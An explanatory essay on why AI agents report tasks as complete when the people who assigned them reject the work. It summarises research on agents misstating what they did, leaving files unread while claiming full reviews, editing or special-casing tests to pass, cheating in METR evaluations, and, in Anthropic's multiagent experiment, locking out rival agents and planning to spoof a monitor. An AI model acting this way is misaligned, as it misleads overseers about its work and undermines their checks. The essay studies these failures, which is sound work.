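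Many useful edits destroy information, so nobody could reverse them from the result alone. Laban and colleagues get round this by telling the model to save what it would need, such as the original order of a document's sections, in a separate file. The shop's owner could likewise have the executor save both original records each time it merges a pair. The executor could then restore all 1,000 records and pass the reversal test, even though it had merged ten couples and missed 15 duplicates. The test would show that the owner can recover the lost customers, but the owner would need another check to discover that any were missing.

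## Why do executors report tasks complete that the specifier rejects?

The shop's owner rejected the customer table because the two agents had read "duplicate" differently. An owner might reject an executor's work for four other reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | What happens in the shop | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Different readings of the task | The executor merges records that share an email address, but the owner wants one record per person | Agreeing how to treat a couple who share an address |
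| Different beliefs about the world | The executor cleaned an old copy of the table and thinks the shop is using it | Looking at the shop's current table together |
| Different thresholds | Both know that three duplicates remain, but only the executor thinks this is good enough | Agreeing how many duplicates may remain |
| Different views of side effects | Nobody appears twice, but merging deleted the purchase histories | Agreeing what the work must leave unchanged |
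| Different incentives | The executor skipped half the table and earns its fee by reporting success | Paying the same for an honest report of failure |

The owner can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. For example, the owner could give both agents the current table and the merge log. An executor that had cleaned an old copy would see its mistake and withdraw its claim that the task is complete. The executor with the email rule wouldn't, because the log would show that it merged records with the same address, as it intended.

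If they still disagree, the owner can ask whether the executor would accept some made-up tables, such as one that merges a couple into one record, one that contains three duplicates, and one that lacks the purchase histories. The owner has stated all the facts about these tables, so a disagreement over one points to a different reading, threshold or view of side effects. If the executor agrees about the facts and about every made-up table but still reports success, the owner should ask what it gains from that report.

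This method can mislead. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that agents may keep their final answers even after receiving corrections or new evidence, so a dispute about facts can continue after both agents have seen them. Causes can also combine. An executor paid per job may glance at ten rows, see no duplicates and honestly believe that none remain. A language model's incentive may come from training that rewarded reports of success, and the model needn't intend to deceive anyone.

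### Counting failures

Studies that count failures mostly sort them by what went wrong, not by why. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a classification of failures in systems where several language-model agents work together. Six experts helped build it from 150 records of agents' work. Their agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A language model then applied the classification to 1,642 records from seven systems.

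System design, including how tasks and roles were specified, accounted for 44.2% of the failures, coordination between agents for 32.3%, and verification for 23.5%. Agents stopping too early, a type of verification failure, made up 6.2% of all failures.

Verification probably matters more to false completion claims than its share of failures suggests, because an early mistake reaches the specifier only if no later check catches it. Cemri and colleagues added a check against the overall objective to ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, and reported an improvement of 15.6%.

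The shares are approximate. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that failed runs often finish without any error signal, and that language models given identical inputs can give different explanations for the same failure. Even a correct label may not identify the cause. For example, an agent might stop early because it read the task narrowly, believed it had finished, or had learned that short runs earn the same reward.

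*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) studied failures from the specifier's side, using 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. The researchers drew up categories from 120 posts that described failures, then used GPT-5.1 to search for categories they had missed. They ended with 23 categories in seven groups, and excluded complaints that an agent lacked the ability to do a task. A GPT-5.1 classifier found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. On 95 posts that humans had also labeled, the classifier's labels were usually right, but it missed about a third of the failures.

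| Category | What the agent does | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded or idle execution | Keeps running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Instruction violation | Ignores an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Execution misrepresentation | Reports actions it didn't take | 10.3% |
| Unsanctioned scope expansion | Does work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Premature termination | Stops before the task is done | 4.5% |
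| Deceptive optimisation | Passes the check without achieving the purpose | 1.9% |

One user's agent, for example, had to make some failing tests pass, and did so by marking them to be skipped.

These percentages describe what people post about, which may differ from what happens to them. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who each read short scenarios for five of the categories and said whether anything similar had happened to them. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many participants reported it.

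Only 4 of 17 participants had experienced deceptive optimisation, compared with 11 of 17 for idle execution. But participants also rated the more severe kinds of failure as harder to notice. Users can easily spot an agent that runs all night without progress, but they may never discover that an agent skipped the tests. The figure for deceptive optimisation may therefore be low partly because some participants experienced it without noticing.

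### Comparing reports with records

Comparing an agent's report with the record of its work can reveal false claims that users miss. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 435 reports from real programming sessions and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support.

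They also studied 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated how far the task had succeeded. The agents had often done real work but concluded too much from it. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the changes to the project's main repository, but the user's change request was linked to a contributor's copy. Another agent tested a plugin with a simulated service and assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

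In both examples, the agent seems to have held a false belief, since it withdrew its claim when the user presented evidence. But the sample includes only claims that agents later admitted were faulty, so it over-represents disputes that can be settled with facts. Dealing with a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further turns from the user and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent time.

The facts were often available before the agent wrote its report. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the earlier records, but not what happened afterwards. It caught about 60% of the unfaithful claims when simply asked to find them, and 87% when given a procedure based on patterns the researchers had found. Many agents could perhaps have corrected their reports by rereading their logs, though GPT-6 Astra may be better at finding unfaithful claims than the models that wrote the reports.

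*AgentSWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build other agents. Nine final reports conflicted with the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the record. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both test cases, although it had never run that version of the file.

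This pattern suggests a bias towards claiming success, but honest mistakes could produce it too. An agent that wrongly thinks it has finished will stop and report success, while one that makes the opposite mistake will probably keep working and discover it.

### Files that nobody opened

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, studied a claim that is easier to check. They asked agents to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and to say how they had scoped the review. Every collection fit in the model's context. A program then checked the record for which files the agent had opened. The test was lenient, because reading one distinctive line counted as opening a file.

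The study covered twelve models and 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. A language model sorted the reports from these runs by whether the agent admitted this, didn't mention it, or falsely claimed a complete review. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Opened every file | Incomplete: admitted it | Incomplete: didn't mention it | Incomplete: claimed a full review |
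|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

An agent that doesn't mention the files it skipped may have understood the task differently from the specifier. It might think a good review means searching for likely problems, and see no reason to list what it didn't open. But if it claims to have read every file when it hasn't, that claim is false however it understood the task.

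The false claims also hid problems. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

The tasks came from only five scenarios, and the researchers designed them to make thorough review demanding, so the percentages don't apply to agents' work in general.

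### Tests that contradict the request

An executor may also know what the specifier wants but satisfy the check instead. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes programming problems with tests and changes the tests to contradict the written description, so an agent can pass only by violating the description. In one problem, a correct program returns 2 for a certain input, but the altered test accepts only 3. In the shop, a similar test might accept only 939 records when there are 940 customers, so an executor could pass by deleting a real customer's record.

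The agents could read and edit the tests but were instructed not to change them. Some changed them anyway. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. On problems from real software projects, made impossible by altering one test value, GPT-5 passed the tests 76% of the time.

On simpler problems, GPT-5 passed as many as 92% of the impossible tasks under looser instructions, but only 1% when the instructions told it to stop and explain if a test conflicted with the description. Some of the original behaviour may therefore have come from a different interpretation of the instructions, since a programmer told to "pass all tests" could reasonably treat the tests as part of the request.

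That explanation doesn't work as well for the larger software projects. With similarly strict instructions, GPT-5 still passed 54% of the tasks whose tests contradicted each other. When Zhong and colleagues let the agents end a task by asking for human help, GPT-5's rate dropped to 9%. The model had to recognise a conflict to use this option, so it had probably done so in many of the runs where it passed. The option reduced o3's rate from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

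### Misreading, weak checking or training?

An executor can merge the wrong records because it misread the task, but misreading doesn't explain why an agent would report opening files it never opened. If misreading is the cause, clearer wording should remove most of the false claims, as it did for GPT-5 on the simpler impossible tasks.

Weak self-checking could explain many of the cases from real programming sessions, where an agent ran a narrow test and assumed that everything else worked. It explains the file reviews less well. If agents had merely lost track, they would claim a full review more often after missing one file than after missing nearly all of them. But Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read almost all of it. More capable models in the same family weren't more honest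 about incomplete reviews, so the problem is probably not a lack of ability.

A further experiment required some agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents. These agents opened more files and left fewer gaps, but they were no more open about the gaps that remained. Depending on the model, between 83% and 100% of the reports on incomplete reviews failed to disclose that the review was incomplete.

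Training that rewards apparent success would explain these results, and it could produce them in two ways. In *specification gaming*, the grader can't tell finished work from a convincing report, so false reports sometimes earn a reward and the model learns to produce them. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the training tasks are easy enough that the model always does what it reports. Aiming to finish and aiming to appear finished then earn the same reward, and the difference shows only when the model meets a more tedious task. Training records could help tell the two apart, because specification gaming requires cases where a false report earned a reward.

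Some direct evidence supports the first of these. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed false claims by its model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Yet the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. Either the training didn't carry over to long reviews, or other parts of training counteracted it.

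The study didn't vary the training, so it can't show how much of the problem training causes. Weak checking may also result from training, since a model that earns the same reward whether or not it rereads its log isn't trained to reread it. A more decisive experiment would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, with the first graded only on its final report and the second graded by someone who also sees the log. If the first copy made more false claims on new tasks, the reward would be the likely cause. Having both copies compare their reports with their logs before submitting them would show how much of the problem better checking could fix.

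### When cheating counts as success

If an executor passes a check by breaking the rules, the specifier has to decide whether the task was completed. METR (2026) faced this decision in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, which is how long a software task takes humans when the model can complete it half the time. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

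| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for counting cheating attempts can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheating attempts. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts. If the model cheats on every attempt, discarding them leaves no data, as happened with several of METR's long tasks.

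METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the specifier cares how the work gets done. But an agent that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so the lowest figure may understate its ability. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also believes the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the difference may again come from how the model reads the task.

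### One back end, three languages

Executors can understand their tasks correctly and still be unable to complete them all. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of one Claude model had to rewrite the same Python back end (the part of a program that runs on a server), one in Go, one in Rust and one in TypeScript. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model it tested, watching each run for four hours.

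The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down competing work. One Claude Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust back end identify itself as TypeScript, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone. If the plan worked, an agent that trusted its monitor could honestly but mistakenly report that a TypeScript back end was running.

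Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others, or didn't settle. With the more capable Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of these an agent first locked out the others and then reversed the lockout. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. The Rust agent expected to win and looked for measures that would seem neutral. The losing agents then accepted Rust and gave up their own instructions.

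In many of the runs that ended in a truce, agents left messages or files in which they apologised, explained the conflict and asked for a person to intervene. Anthropic gives no figures on what the agents told their users in their final reports, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent claimed to have completed a migration that another agent had replaced. If the Go agent had reported honestly, it would have said that the back end now ran in Rust because the agents had held a contest. The person who had asked for Go could believe this and still reject the result, because they had never agreed to let a contest decide the language.
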